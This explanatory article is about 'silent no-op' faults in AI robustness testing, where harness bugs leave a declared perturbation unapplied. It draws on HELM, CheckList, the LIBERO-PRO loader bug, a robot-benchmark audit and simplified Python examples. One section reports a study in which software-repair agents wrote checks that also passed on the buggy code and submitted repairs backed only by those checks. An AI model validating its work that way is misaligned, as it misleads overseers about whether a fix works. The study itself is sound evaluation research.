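# Silent no-op perturbations in AI evaluation: when a robustness test does not change the input

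## What does it mean for a perturbation to do nothing?

A silent no-op perturbation is a fault in AI testing in which the software records a small change to a model's input, but the model receives the original input. ("No-op" is short for "no operation", a programming term for an instruction that has no effect.) The evaluator wants to know whether such a change affects the answer. Since the input is the same, the answer usually is too, which looks like evidence that the model is robust but gives no information about robustness.

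Robustness tests start from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A benchmark score comes from one particular wording of each question, and people who rely on the score want to know whether it stays about the same under changes that shouldn't matter. So they add typos to the questions, reword them, or reorder the answer options, and run the model again. Each deliberate, declared change is a perturbation. Some are very mild. Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations*, a documentation page for its HELM benchmark suite, includes one that turns "She is a doctor, and I am a student" into "She's a doctor, and I'm a student".

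*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method based on an idea from software engineering, and defined two tests that use perturbations. In an invariance test, the perturbation should not change the right answer, and the model passes if its prediction stays the same. In a directional test, the perturbation should matter, and the model passes if its prediction changes in a specified way. Neither test needs an answer key because, as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains, CheckList checks whether the outputs from the original and perturbed inputs stand in the expected relation, not whether either output is correct. Both tests therefore assume that the two inputs differ, which seems too obvious to state.

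When the perturbation does reach the model, the effect can be large. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) scored models by their worst result over a set of perturbations. On the question-answering benchmark NarrativeQA, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia fell from 72.6% to 38.9%. That model is old, but in *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) still found average performance falling by up to about 21% under changes that preserve the expected answer and everything needed to reach it. A flat result is therefore worth reporting, provided the perturbation reached the model.

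### From a dataset record to a score

Evaluators run benchmarks with an evaluation harness, which is software that loads the test items, builds the model's inputs, calls the model and scores its answers. One of the most popular is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, its developers, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), describe a task as a data source, a prompt format, a step that turns formatted prompts into model requests, and rules for processing the outputs and calculating the final metric. Brittlebench is a wrapper around this harness. It applies its perturbations and then runs the task as usual, so a perturbation reaches the model only if the later stages, which other people wrote, preserve the change.

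A constructed question shows the line at work. The dataset holds a record with three fields:

- question: "Which gas do plants take in during photosynthesis?"
- choices: oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, helium
- answer: the second choice

A typo perturbation copies a record and replaces a letter in the question field with one from a neighbouring key, so "take" becomes "tske". The choices and the answer are unchanged.

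Next comes rendering. A template takes the fields of the record and lays them out as a single string, the prompt:

```
Which gas do plants tske in during photosynthesis?
A. oxygen
B. carbon dioxide
C. nitrogen
D. helium
Answer:
```

Many evaluations also put a few solved questions in front of this one, which practitioners call few-shot examples.

The network computes on numbers, which a tokeniser produces by cutting the string into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replacing each piece with its number. A common word such as "take" will usually be one piece, while "tske" will usually break into two or more, so the typo changes the sequence of numbers. In lm-eval, the component that wraps the model does this. The harness passes it strings, and Biderman and colleagues say that they treat a model together with its tokeniser as a single system. This is a sensible design, but it means that the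 requests on the harness's side are still text and not yet the numbers the network computes on.

The harness then gets the model's answer in one of two ways. It can calculate the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and take the most probable option as the answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes lm-eval as working this way on multiple-choice tasks, with a log-likelihood (the logarithm of that probability) for every option. Alternatively, the model can write a reply from which the software extracts the answer. Romanou and colleagues used this second method. Their instructions let the model reason freely but told it to put the letter of its choice inside a marked tag, and a filter kept only that letter.

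An item scores 1 if the answer is B and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average score over all items. The evaluator computes it once with the original records and once with the perturbed ones, then publishes the difference.

### The condition in symbols

Write x for the test item, g for the perturbation, R for rendering, T for tokenisation and f for the model. The model's answer to the original item is f(T(R(x))), and its answer to the perturbed item is f(T(R(g(x)))). The perturbation is a no-op on x when

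T(R(g(x))) = T(R(x)).

Each side of the equation is a delivered input, meaning the data the model computes on. This is the final token sequence for a language model and the array of pixel values for a model that reads images. With a closed model, which the evaluator can reach only through a company's servers, the evaluator often cannot see the token sequence. The delivered input then has to mean the last request the evaluator can see, and the condition reduces to R(g(x)) = R(x).

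The condition does not involve the model f. Whether a perturbation was a no-op depends only on the data and software, so in principle one can check it without calling the model.

Equality can set in at any of three points along the line, and it carries forward but not backward:

g(x) = x ⟹ R(g(x)) = R(x) ⟹ T(R(g(x))) = T(R(x)).

If the perturbed record is identical to the original, everything after it is identical too. But if the records differ, the difference can still disappear at either later step, so comparing the stored records is not enough to tell whether the perturbation did anything.

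A perturbation can disappear during rendering. Suppose it shuffles the four gases in the example, but the harness uses a "cloze" template, which shows the model only the question, and then scores the text of each option as a continuation. The stored records differ, since one lists oxygen first and the other lists helium first, but the model processes the same four sequences in both runs (question plus "oxygen", question plus "helium" and so on) because the order of the options was never part of any prompt. A perturbation can also disappear during tokenisation. If it puts the whole prompt into lower case, and the model's tokeniser already converts all text to lower case before splitting it, the rendered prompts differ visibly but the network receives the same numbers.

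The comparison requires R to be the same function in both runs. If the harness draws its few-shot examples at random each time, the two prompts will differ even where g did nothing, and the difference will look as if g caused it. Fixing the seed for the random draw removes this problem. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* fixes the seed for another reason, so that every version of every model gets the same examples.

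A no-op perturbation is silent if the log, the results file or the published table still lists it as applied to x, and no error or warning contradicts that record. If the harness prints "0 words changed in item 17", the no-op is not silent, and a careful evaluator will catch it.

A run covers many items, and the condition may hold for all of them or only for some. In a total no-op it holds for every item, as when the setting that switches the perturbation on never reaches the code that would apply it. In a partial no-op it holds for some items and fails for others. The contraction rule from HELM would produce one on any benchmark where part of the questions contain nothing to contract. The no-op share, q, is the fraction of supposedly perturbed items whose delivered input is unchanged:

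q = (number of items with T(R(g(x))) = T(R(x))) / (number of items recorded as perturbed).

A total no-op has q = 1, and a partial one has q between 0 and 1. The changed share, 1 − q, is the fraction of the benchmark on which robustness was tested.

### Things that resemble the fault

A model may receive the changed input and still give the same answer: T(R(g(x))) ≠ T(R(x)), while f gives the same output for both. This is what an invariance test is designed to detect, but from the score alone it can look the same as a no-op. In Brittlebench, adding spaces around punctuation marks changed the average accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 over six multiple-choice benchmarks from 78.64% to 78.45%, and that of the small open model Qwen-4b from 75.71% to 75.69%. Qwen-4b's drop of 0.02 points is about what one would expect from a no-op, but the perturbation probably did change the input, since the same added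 spaces coincided with a drop of 3.68 points for GPT-5, which would be odd if they had done nothing. Brittlebench also reports an average similarity of 0.962 between the original and perturbed texts, on a scale where identical texts score 1. This supports the general claim that the texts changed, but it compares input texts and averages over many kinds of perturbation, so it does not show what any one model received for any one item.

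A negative control is a deliberate no-op. H2O Sonar is a toolkit for testing language models and applications that use them, and its documentation page, *Perturbations*, lists a "Copy Perturbator" alongside tools that insert typos or swap in synonyms. The Copy Perturbator returns its input unchanged. The documentation recommends it as a baseline or control to "verify evaluation pipeline integrity", since any change in the score must come from something other than the text. Here g(x) = x for every item, so the no-op condition holds throughout, and the log records this. When a user perturbs a test case in H2O Sonar, the toolkit links the new prompt to the original and attaches categories that name the method and its intensity. If a typo tool broke and returned its input unchanged, its prompts would be identical to the Copy Perturbator's, and only the category, "typos", would distinguish the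 fault from the control.

The third resemblance is in name only. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) introduced GSM-NoOp, a dataset of grade-school arithmetic problems to which they added statements that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. They chose the term "No-Op" because the statements "carry no operational significance". In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, which is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model the researchers tested, by more than 65% in the worst case.

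These models date from 2024, and researchers dispute how much the wider study shows about reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models on GSM-Symbolic, the parent dataset with altered names and numbers, and found that the altered questions had a statistically significant effect on only 8. This dispute does not affect the distinction between GSM-NoOp and a silent no-op. The clause added in GSM-NoOp does not affect the arithmetic, but it does change the input, which is why a model could mistakenly subtract the five kiwis it mentions. A silent no-op is nearly the opposite, because the perturbation leaves the input unchanged and the test therefore cannot show how the model would respond to the intended change.

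### Two runs with the same score

The following two logs are made up for illustration. Both runs apply a typo perturbation to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, including the one about photosynthesis, and score the answers by log-likelihood, which involves no random sampling.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | typos | typos |
| Items recorded as perturbed | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
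| Errors and warnings | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy, original questions | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, perturbed questions | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Item 17, prompt in the original run | "Which gas do plants take in…" | "Which gas do plants take in…" |
| Item 17, prompt in the perturbed run | "Which gas do plants tske in…" | "Which gas do plants take in…" |

In run A, the model read a typo in every question and scored the same as before. In run B, the perturbation left the text unchanged, so the model answered the same thousand questions twice. A published results table would normally contain the accuracy figures and the name of the perturbation, which are the same for both runs.

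## Why does a test that changes nothing look like a pass?

In run B above, the typo tool failed and the model got a clean result. No one had to misread the scores for this to happen. It follows from how an invariance test works:

1. In an invariance test, the model passes an item if its answer is the same before and after the perturbation.
2. If the perturbation is a no-op, the model computes on the same input both times.
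3. A model that computes on the same input twice gives the same answer, apart from random variation.
4. Therefore, if the perturbation is a no-op, the model passes, apart from random variation.

The argument applies to any model, even one that would fail because of a single misplaced comma.

| | Perturbation reaches the model | Silent no-op |
|---|---|---|
| Robust model | Same answer, pass | Same answer, pass |
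| Fragile model | Different answer, fail | Same answer, pass |

As an invented example, suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be fragile or robust, and that there is a 10% chance the perturbation code does nothing. A robust model always passes. A fragile model passes 10% of the time if the code works and always if it doesn't, or 19% of the time overall. After a pass, the evaluator should be 84% confident that the model is robust, compared with 91% if the code were known to work. The probability that the code did nothing should also rise, from 10% to 17%. A pass is therefore a weak reason to suspect the code, but few people probably react that way, since we mostly look for bugs when a result disappoints us.

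### Which way each kind of test errs

Most benchmarks measure capability, and a fault in one usually lowers the score. Suppose the template drops the answer options from every question, including the four gases in the photosynthesis question. The model can only guess a letter, and accuracy falls from 81.4% to about 25%. Anyone who expected a score near 80% will open the logs. Reading a failed run can even reveal that the model did well. Anthropic describes a booking task on which the grader failed Claude Opus 4.5, although the model had found a better solution than the benchmark allowed for.

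Faults in a capability test can also inflate the score. If the template printed the correct letter after "Answer:", accuracy would jump to nearly 100%, and a developer pleased with the result might be slow to investigate. But other faults in a capability test lower the score, whereas a no-op in an invariance test always pushes the result towards a pass.

In a directional test, where the expected answer changes with the input, a silent no-op usually looks like a failure. Suppose the perturbation changes "take in" to "release", so that the question becomes "Which gas do plants release during photosynthesis?" and the expected answer changes from carbon dioxide to oxygen. If the model still receives the original question, the scorer marks carbon dioxide wrong, though it is correct for that question, and accepts oxygen. If every expected answer changes and no input does, a model that got 81.4%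 of the original questions right can get at most 18.6% of the "changed" ones. *Faster and Better?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for robot-control models, lists a conflict of this kind in LIBERO-PRO, where stale prompts contradicted the updated task on whether a stove should be on or off.

An evaluator will probably notice a collapse like this but can easily misread it. If they already suspect that the model has memorised the benchmark, they will take the repeated old answers as confirmation.

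Some directional tests lack even this protection. *Beyond Accuracy* includes monotonicity, the requirement that a prediction move in only one direction, among the relationships a test can check. Suppose an evaluator adds a rude sentence to a customer review and requires that the predicted sentiment not become more positive. If the sentence never reaches the model, the prediction stays the same and the test passes. The test catches a no-op only if it requires the sentiment to become more negative.

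### Assay sensitivity in clinical trials

Drug researchers have long dealt with trials in which "no difference" is the good result. Such a trial needs assay sensitivity, the ability "to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment", as defined in FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10.

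When a trial can't detect differences between treatments, the harm depends on what the trial is for. A superiority trial is meant to show that a new drug works better than a comparison, often a placebo. If it can't detect differences, it won't show that the drug is better. A non-inferiority trial is meant to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a chosen margin. If it can't detect differences, a useless drug may pass. The FDA points out that two treatments also look alike when neither worked in the trial.

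One cause on the FDA's list is poor compliance, where patients don't take the drug as they should. This is probably the closest medical equivalent of a no-op, since the assigned treatment never enters the body.

The closest match to an invariance test is a drug safety comparison, in which researchers give one group the drug and another a placebo and hope to find the same rate of some side effect in both. The FDA says that interpreting equal rates requires knowing that the trial would have detected the side effect if the drug had caused it. The trial should therefore ordinarily include a third treatment that does cause it. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is a positive control, a perturbation so damaging that the score must fall if it reaches the model.

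Without such a direct demonstration, the FDA infers assay sensitivity in a non-inferiority trial only if similar past trials regularly detected differences and the conduct of the present trial did not undermine its ability to do so. Evaluators often can meet the first condition. For example, Liang and colleagues found a drop of more than 30 points on NarrativeQA, which is good evidence that perturbations can hurt a model, but it doesn't show that somebody else's code perturbed the input in a different run.

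In a superiority trial, the sponsor has a strong reason to be careful, because careless work tends to hide the difference the sponsor hopes to find. According to the guideline, there may be a "much weaker stimulus" to take the same care in a non-inferiority trial. Some incentive remains, because errors that add random variation widen the confidence interval and make it harder to rule out a difference larger than the margin. A developer who reports two accuracy figures with no margin and no interval lacks even that incentive.

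The parallel is limited because assay sensitivity covers much more than delivery. For example, a trial can lose it because the patients would have recovered anyway. Likewise, a typo can reach the model on every item and the test can still be too weak to reveal anything, perhaps because the questions are too easy. Proving that the input changed therefore rules out only one cause of insensitivity. But delivery is easier to check in an evaluation than in a trial, because software can compare two token sequences exactly, while a doctor cannot easily check whether each patient swallowed each pill.

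Medicine does not offer a finished standard to copy either. EFSPI (2024), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, complains that the guideline is not specific enough on several points, including how to interpret "assay sensitivity".

### Vacuity in model checking

Engineers use model checking to verify designs such as computer chips. A program checks whether every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the system satisfies a specification. A typical specification is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". If a fault in the design prevents any request from ever being made, no request goes without a grant, so the checker reports success. The specification holds vacuously, because its condition never occurs.

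Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, describe an imbalance in model-checking tools that makes this easy to overlook. When a specification fails, the checker can supply a counterexample, a behaviour that violates it, for the engineer to study. When the specification holds, most tools supply nothing comparable. They write of a growing awareness that engineers should suspect an error even after a successful check.

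The remedy is to make the test harder and check whether the system still passes. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. The specification in the example could be strengthened to "every request is eventually followed by something impossible". If the design still passes, there were no requests. The paper credits Beer and colleagues with an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of properties, which Kupferman and Vardi extended to more expressive specifications.

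Passing an invariance test means that, for every item whose delivered input changed, the answer stayed the same. In a total no-op, this is true because no delivered input changed. Any other claim about the answers to changed inputs would be true for the same reason.

But a vacuity detector might not catch the fault. A harness actually checks something closer to "for every item recorded as perturbed, the answer stayed the same". The log records 1,000 such items, so the condition is met 1,000 times and the check is not vacuous. The fault is a mismatch between the record and the delivered input, which the specification doesn't mention. For vacuity detection to help, the evaluator first has to add an explicit condition to the test that the delivered input changed.

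Vacuity is also all-or-nothing, so it describes a partial no-op poorly. If a typo is actually inserted in only one of 1,000 items, the condition has been met once and the claim is no longer strictly vacuous, although the other 999 items tested nothing. For a benchmark, we need the no-op share, q, which is the fraction of items the perturbation left unchanged.

### Passing tests that miss the bug

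There seems to be no published count of how often perturbation tests pass because they left the input unchanged. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured a related problem in AI agents that fix software. These agents usually run tests after editing code, and may treat a pass as a sign that the bug is gone. In Xu and Wu's example, an agent edits a date-formatting routine that handles regional settings wrongly, then writes a test that checks whether the output is a string. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the edit.

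To find such cases, Xu and Wu recorded the checks that agents ran after their first edit to the production code. They separated each check from the agent's repair and replayed it on three versions of the program: the buggy original, the agent's version, and the developers' fixed version. A check that passes on the original cannot distinguish the buggy program from the repaired one.

The main experiment used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol on 110 tasks, with 643 completed runs. It yielded 2,548 checks that had passed for the agent and that Xu and Wu could compare across versions:

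| Result of replaying the check | Checks |
|---|---|
| Fails on the bug, passes on the developers' fix | 1,007 |
| Fails on the bug, fails on the developers' fix | 370 |
| Passes on the bug, passes on the developers' fix | 1,141 |
| Passes on the bug, fails on the developers' fix | 30 |

The last two rows make up 46.0% of the total. When the agents worked without extra messages, 72.9% of runs had at least one check that failed on the buggy program, but 23.8% ended with a submitted repair supported only by uninformative passes.

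Xu and Wu then told the agent, after a passing check, whether the same check also passed on the original program. With this information, 13.6% of runs ended with only uninformative passes, compared with 21.4% for agents that received only a general reminder to consider whether their checks were relevant. The 7.8-point difference was statistically significant but smaller than the 10 points they had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The agents didn't fix detectably more bugs. In a smaller trial with a second model, gpt-5.6-terra, the reminder seemed to help, but adding the result from the original program had no detectable further effect.

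These figures are not estimates of how often perturbations fail. A no-op provides less information than an uninformative repair check, which still runs on the edited program and can show that the edit hasn't broken something else. The study also covers only two models from one company and benchmarks built on Python projects, and it leaves out checks from before the first edit, some of which may have exposed the bug. Evaluators can still ask whether an invariance test would have passed anyway, as the replay did for repair checks. Xu and Wu could answer that question because they had a program they knew was broken. For an invariance test, the counterpart would be a model the evaluator knows is fragile.

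### Wouldn't somebody notice?

A sceptic might reply that a total no-op is easy to notice. Real typos nearly always change a few answers, so any competent researcher will be suspicious if a thousand perturbed questions produce exactly the same answers as the originals.

This is a fair point about run B, where the scoring involved no random sampling and the researcher could compare the answers one by one. It is weaker when the model writes out its replies. As Liang and colleagues note, a language model generates text "probabilistically", so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose the accuracy is 81.4% in the original run and 80.9% in the supposedly perturbed one. Asking the same questions twice could produce that half-point gap. But one might also expect typos to lower a good model's accuracy by about that much, so a researcher could naturally report that the model is "largely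 robust to typos".

A partial no-op is even harder to spot, because some of the perturbations work and change the answers. The overall drop in score is too small, but the evaluator doesn't know how large it should have been.

Whether anyone checks the code also depends on what result they hoped for. A researcher trying to show that models are fragile will be frustrated by a flat result and will probably check. A developer testing a model before release has much less reason to, especially if the score drops by half a point, which looks more convincing than no drop at all.

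## How can a perturbation be declared but never applied?

In a typical harness, one piece of code records which perturbation the evaluator chose, and another builds the prompt. A single missing word in the code can break the connection between them. The log still lists the perturbation when this happens, because it records the evaluator's choice and not the resulting prompt. The code examples in this section are invented and written in simplified Python. They use the typo that turns "take" into "tske" in the photosynthesis question.

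### The setting stops halfway

```python
def evaluate(items, perturbation="none"):
    prompts = [render(perturb(item, perturbation)) for item in items]
    return score(prompts)

def run(items, perturbation):
    log("perturbation", perturbation)
    return evaluate(items)
```

The user calls `run(items, "typos")`. `run` logs "typos" but then calls `evaluate` without passing the setting on, so `evaluate` uses its default, "none", and runs on the original questions. Without that default, Python would stop and report a missing argument. Functions that accept any named option and ignore the ones they don't recognise are risky for the same reason. A user who misspells the option as `pertubation="typos"` gets the default and no error message.

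Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, describe a real fault of this kind in COMET, a tool that scores machine translations. One of its settings accepts the value "sparsemax", the name of a function that turns a list of numbers into weights, so a configuration with that value passes COMET's checks. But two of the tool's model classes don't forward the setting to the shared code underneath, which uses its default, a different function called softmax. The scores then deviate from the documented behaviour, and no error appears. Someone who ran one of these models with each function, to see whether the choice mattered, would have compared softmax with softmax. The setting doesn't perturb a test input, though, so the fault shows that a declared option can be silently ignored, but it isn't an example of a silent no-op in a robustness test.

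### The program discards the changed copy

```python
def add_typo(item):
    changed = dict(item)
    changed["question"] = changed["question"].replace("take", "tske")
    return changed

for item in items:
    add_typo(item)
    log(item["id"], "typos")
    prompts.append(render(item))
```

Here `add_typo` copies the record, puts the typo into the copy and returns it, but the loop discards the copy and renders the original. The first line of the loop should have been `item = add_typo(item)`.

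Programmers deliberately make functions like `add_typo` work on a copy to protect the original data, which the evaluator needs for the comparison. A test of `add_typo` on its own would pass because the mistake is in the code that calls it.

The opposite mistake can have the same result. Suppose `add_typo` changes the record itself, and the harness renders the "original" and "perturbed" prompts afterwards. Both prompts now contain "tske", so the evaluator compares two identical inputs, neither of which is the true original. *Faster and Better?* reports a related fault in RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots in simulation. RoboTwin's code changes the limits on where clutter may lie without first copying them, so the changes accumulate across trials and the scene depends on how many trials have already run.

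### The cache returns an old answer

```python
def get_answer(item):
    prompt = render(item)
    log(item["id"], prompt)
    if item["id"] not in cache:
        cache[item["id"]] = model(prompt)
    return cache[item["id"]]
```

Running a large model costs money, so a harness may cache answers and reuse them. In this example, the harness stores each answer under the item's identifier. The evaluator runs the original questions first, which fills the cache. Adding a typo to item 17 doesn't change its identifier, so when the evaluator runs the modified questions, the harness finds the original answer and returns it without calling the model.

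This error is hard to catch because an evaluator who checks the log will find the correct prompt, containing "tske", even though no model ever received it. The cache should store answers under the full prompt, the model's name and its settings. If the program instead caches rendered prompts under the item's identifier, the model does run a second time, but on the original question.

### The loader reads the old text

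```python
record["question_typos"] = add_typo(record["question"])
save(record)

# elsewhere, in a harness someone else wrote earlier
prompt = template.format(question=record["question"])
```

The perturbation code can save the altered question in a new field while the older harness still reads the original field. The best-documented silent no-op is a fault of this type.

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. It has four suites of ten tasks each. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models score above 90% on LIBERO largely because they have memorised the training tasks. Its extended version of the benchmark perturbs the objects, their positions, the instruction, the task and the environment.

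Two of these perturbations should give the model a different instruction. The semantic perturbation rewords the instruction but keeps the goal, so it is an invariance test. The task perturbation is a directional test because it changes the goal, for example by replacing "Pick up the mug" with "Pick up the butter".

In both cases, LIBERO-PRO writes the new instruction into a language field inside the task's definition file. But *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that the released evaluation code takes the instruction from the file's name, which the perturbation leaves unchanged, so the model receives the original instruction. *RageVLA* (2026) describes the same fault and says the rewording test therefore "equals the unperturbed suite".

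In the task perturbation, the program that checks for success uses the new goal while the model still has the old instruction. This caused the stove conflict in *Faster and Better?*, where the model receives "turn on the stove" but the checker requires the stove to be off, so a model that follows the instruction fails.

The loader's behavior seems to have been a bug, although it matches a literal reading of Zhou and colleagues' formal definition of a task perturbation, in which the success condition changes but the symbol for the instruction doesn't. The notation is probably just loose, since their own example changes the instruction. According to *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, the maintainers have also acknowledged the problem in the project's official repository and recommended a fix.

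One line of loading code could make the same model look very robust to rewording and incapable of new tasks. The published results fit this pattern. On the page that accompanies the *LIBERO-Pro* software, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) list success rates for the model OpenVLA of 0.96 to 0.98 under rewording, depending on the suite, and 0.00 under the task perturbation on all four suites. The paper attributes the apparent stability largely to overfitting. But if a model received the original instruction instead of the reworded one, that alone would explain its stability under rewording.

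But this doesn't prove the leaderboard is wrong. Evaluators run their own code, some of which may read the correct field, and *RageVLA* could not determine which source of instructions each entry used. Zhou and colleagues have other evidence of overfitting. When they replaced an instruction with the nonsense string "fdsgfdsgsd", the model still picked up the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket.

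### An audit of seven robot benchmarks

*Faster and Better?* found the stove conflict while investigating why some sped-up robot-control models succeeded more often than the originals on some tasks. The methods used to speed them up only approximate the original model's calculations and add no ability, so they shouldn't raise the success rate.

To find out why, the researchers plotted the paths of the objects and the robot's gripper against the region in which the checker counts a success, and watched videos only where the plot looked wrong. (Recording every trial would have added about 85% to the running time.) When they found a fault, they inspected other tasks that used the same loader, template or checker, and the corresponding parts of other benchmarks. Across seven benchmarks they found 22 bugs:

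| Type of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction omits something the checker requires | 6 | The checker wants a shoe to point a certain way, but the instruction only asks for it to be on the mat |
| The instruction conflicts with the demonstrations or checker | 3 | The instruction asks the robot to grasp a painting, but the checker rewards pressing a button |
| The model receives the wrong text | 3 | LIBERO-PRO's old filenames |
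| The starting scene is invalid | 3 | The robot must carry an object between two counters that are the same counter |
| Settings that should be fixed vary between runs | 4 | A benchmark called VLABench doesn't pass the requested seed to its scene generator |
| The scene depends on earlier trials | 2 | RoboTwin's accumulating clutter limits |
| A restored scene lacks its original targets | 1 | The checker judges a saved success against targets from another scene |

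Most of these have nothing to do with perturbations. Only two, both in LIBERO-PRO, stopped a declared perturbation from fully reaching the model. One is the filename bug. The other affects the environment perturbation and loads a new scene with old object positions. The count of 22 therefore doesn't show how common silent no-ops are, also because the researchers chose where to look by following suspicious scores.

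Searching this way also tends to miss false passes, such as a rewording test on which every version of a model scores about 97%. The task perturbation uses the same loader, and its near-zero scores are easier to spot.

### Which repair raised which score?

The most dramatic figure in the audit is a rise from 0.4% to 53.2% after repairs to LIBERO-PRO. It's tempting to attach this to the stove, but the figure belongs to a different suite. These are the audit's results for π0.5, a robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence, running at normal speed:

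| Perturbation | Suite | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | LIBERO-Spatial | 0.4% | 53.2% |
| Task | LIBERO-Goal | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Task | LIBERO-Object | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| Rewording | LIBERO-Goal | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| Rewording | LIBERO-Object | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| Position | LIBERO-Spatial | 46.4% | 51.4% |
| Position | LIBERO-Goal | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Position | LIBERO-Object | 16.8% | 18.6% |

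The audit's introduction says the 52.8-point gain was on "one task", but its results table reports it for a whole subset, the task perturbation on LIBERO-Spatial. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains that the ten original tasks in that suite share one goal and differ only in where the objects start. That goal is to move a bowl, so the stove task probably belongs to LIBERO-Goal, where one scene supports ten different goals. The task score for LIBERO-Goal rose from 8.6% to 20.0%, and the audit gives no figure for the stove task alone.

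The filename bug very likely held down the LIBERO-Spatial score. The audit's list of repairs links that bug to these results and gives no score for the bug that loaded old object positions. The position rows also support this explanation, because a position perturbation doesn't alter the instruction. Those scores moved by at most 5 points, perhaps because of another repair or ordinary variation between runs, and effects that small can't explain a gain of 52.8 points.

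The repair also moved the normal-speed model from last place to first on this subset. The audit stresses this change, but it means little because all four versions of the model were practically tied both times, scoring between 0.4% and 0.6% before the repair and between 52.2% and 53.2% after it.

On LIBERO-Object, correcting the instruction raised the task score only to 10.6%. This low score reflects a real weakness in π0.5 rather than a failed repair or impossible tasks. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* tested this with a simple scripted program that reads the target object from the delivered instruction and picks it up, using the object's exact position. The program succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 11.0%, close to the audit's figure. Before the repair, a low score would not have been evidence of this weakness, because the model never received the new task.

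The rewording scores hardly changed. The original result, that π0.5 performs well on reworded instructions, was roughly correct, although a run with the filename loader gave no evidence for it.

Even after the repair, the 96.4% on LIBERO-Goal is probably more informative than the score on LIBERO-Object. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gave unreadable instructions to a single OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites. The model still succeeded in 100% of trials on LIBERO-Object, where the layout of the scene reveals the task, but in only 10% on LIBERO-Goal, where it doesn't. A model that doesn't need the instruction will also succeed when the instruction is reworded. However, π0.5 is a different model and may rely on language more.

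### Half-applied perturbations

A perturbation can have several parts, and the software may apply only some of them. LIBERO-PRO's environment perturbation moves a task to another setting, such as from a living-room table to a kitchen. This requires a new scene and a matching file of starting positions. *Faster and Better?* found that the code saved these files in one directory but loaded them from another, so the new scene used the old positions. The objects started in midair, fell and bounced off the table, and the robot could not complete the task.

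The software's maintainers, Zhou and colleagues, had noticed a similar problem and warn on the software's page that replacing the environment sometimes makes objects move randomly, "for unknown reasons". The mismatched directories are a plausible explanation.

A half-applied perturbation still changes the images, so it is not a no-op. If this happened on every item, the no-op share, q, would be 0, and a simple check that the input changed would pass. The result would then be scored as the model's failure in a kitchen, when the real obstacle was that its target had fallen on the floor.

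The same thing can happen in a text benchmark. In a constructed example, a perturbation shuffles the answer options at random but does not update the answer key. Carbon dioxide is now the third option in the photosynthesis question, but the key still lists the second as correct. The model sees the shuffled options, correctly picks the third and is marked wrong. Over many questions with four options each, accuracy would fall to about 25%, however robust the model was.

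LIBERO-PRO's example code can also reuse files that no longer match the user's settings. For a single perturbation, it generates new files only if the relevant folder doesn't exist, so someone who changes the perturbation's details and reruns the code will get the earlier version. For combinations, the code compares a log with the current settings, but the log lists only which perturbations are on, not what they contain. Because the old files would normally hold an earlier perturbation, the test would usually apply the wrong change rather than leave the input unchanged.

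An evaluator that builds the instruction from the filename can also change more than intended. In LIBERO-PRO, the new instruction was lost because the filename stayed the same. LIBERO-Plus, another extension of LIBERO, builds its instructions the same way but encodes details such as the camera angle in its filenames, and these details leaked into the instruction. As a result, a test meant to change only the camera also added odd text to the prompt.

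*La-JEPA* (2026) and *GenPA* (2026) both report 8,493 affected variants out of 10,030, and *GenPA* identifies the other 1,537 as the variants that perturb language on purpose. In *La-JEPA*, correcting the instructions raised one model, Fast-WAM, by 19.3 points but changed several other types of model by at most 1.4. The unintended text therefore made some models look much more fragile than others in tests that were supposed to be about lighting or cameras.

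### How often does software lose a setting?

Zhao and colleagues provide the broadest data on faults in evaluation software. They collected 19,638 issues from the public GitHub pages of 57 harnesses, where users report bugs, request features and ask questions. Of these, 16,560 were about running evaluations. The researchers agreed on ten root causes using a sample, then had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sort the full set.

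Configuration errors made up 6.95% of the issues, or about 1,150. This category covers values that "fail to propagate correctly", but also missing values and unsuitable defaults. Validation gaps, where the software doesn't properly check its inputs, outputs or internal state, made up 17.17%, or about 2,840. Each of the five stages, from installation to reporting, had more than 10% of these gaps.

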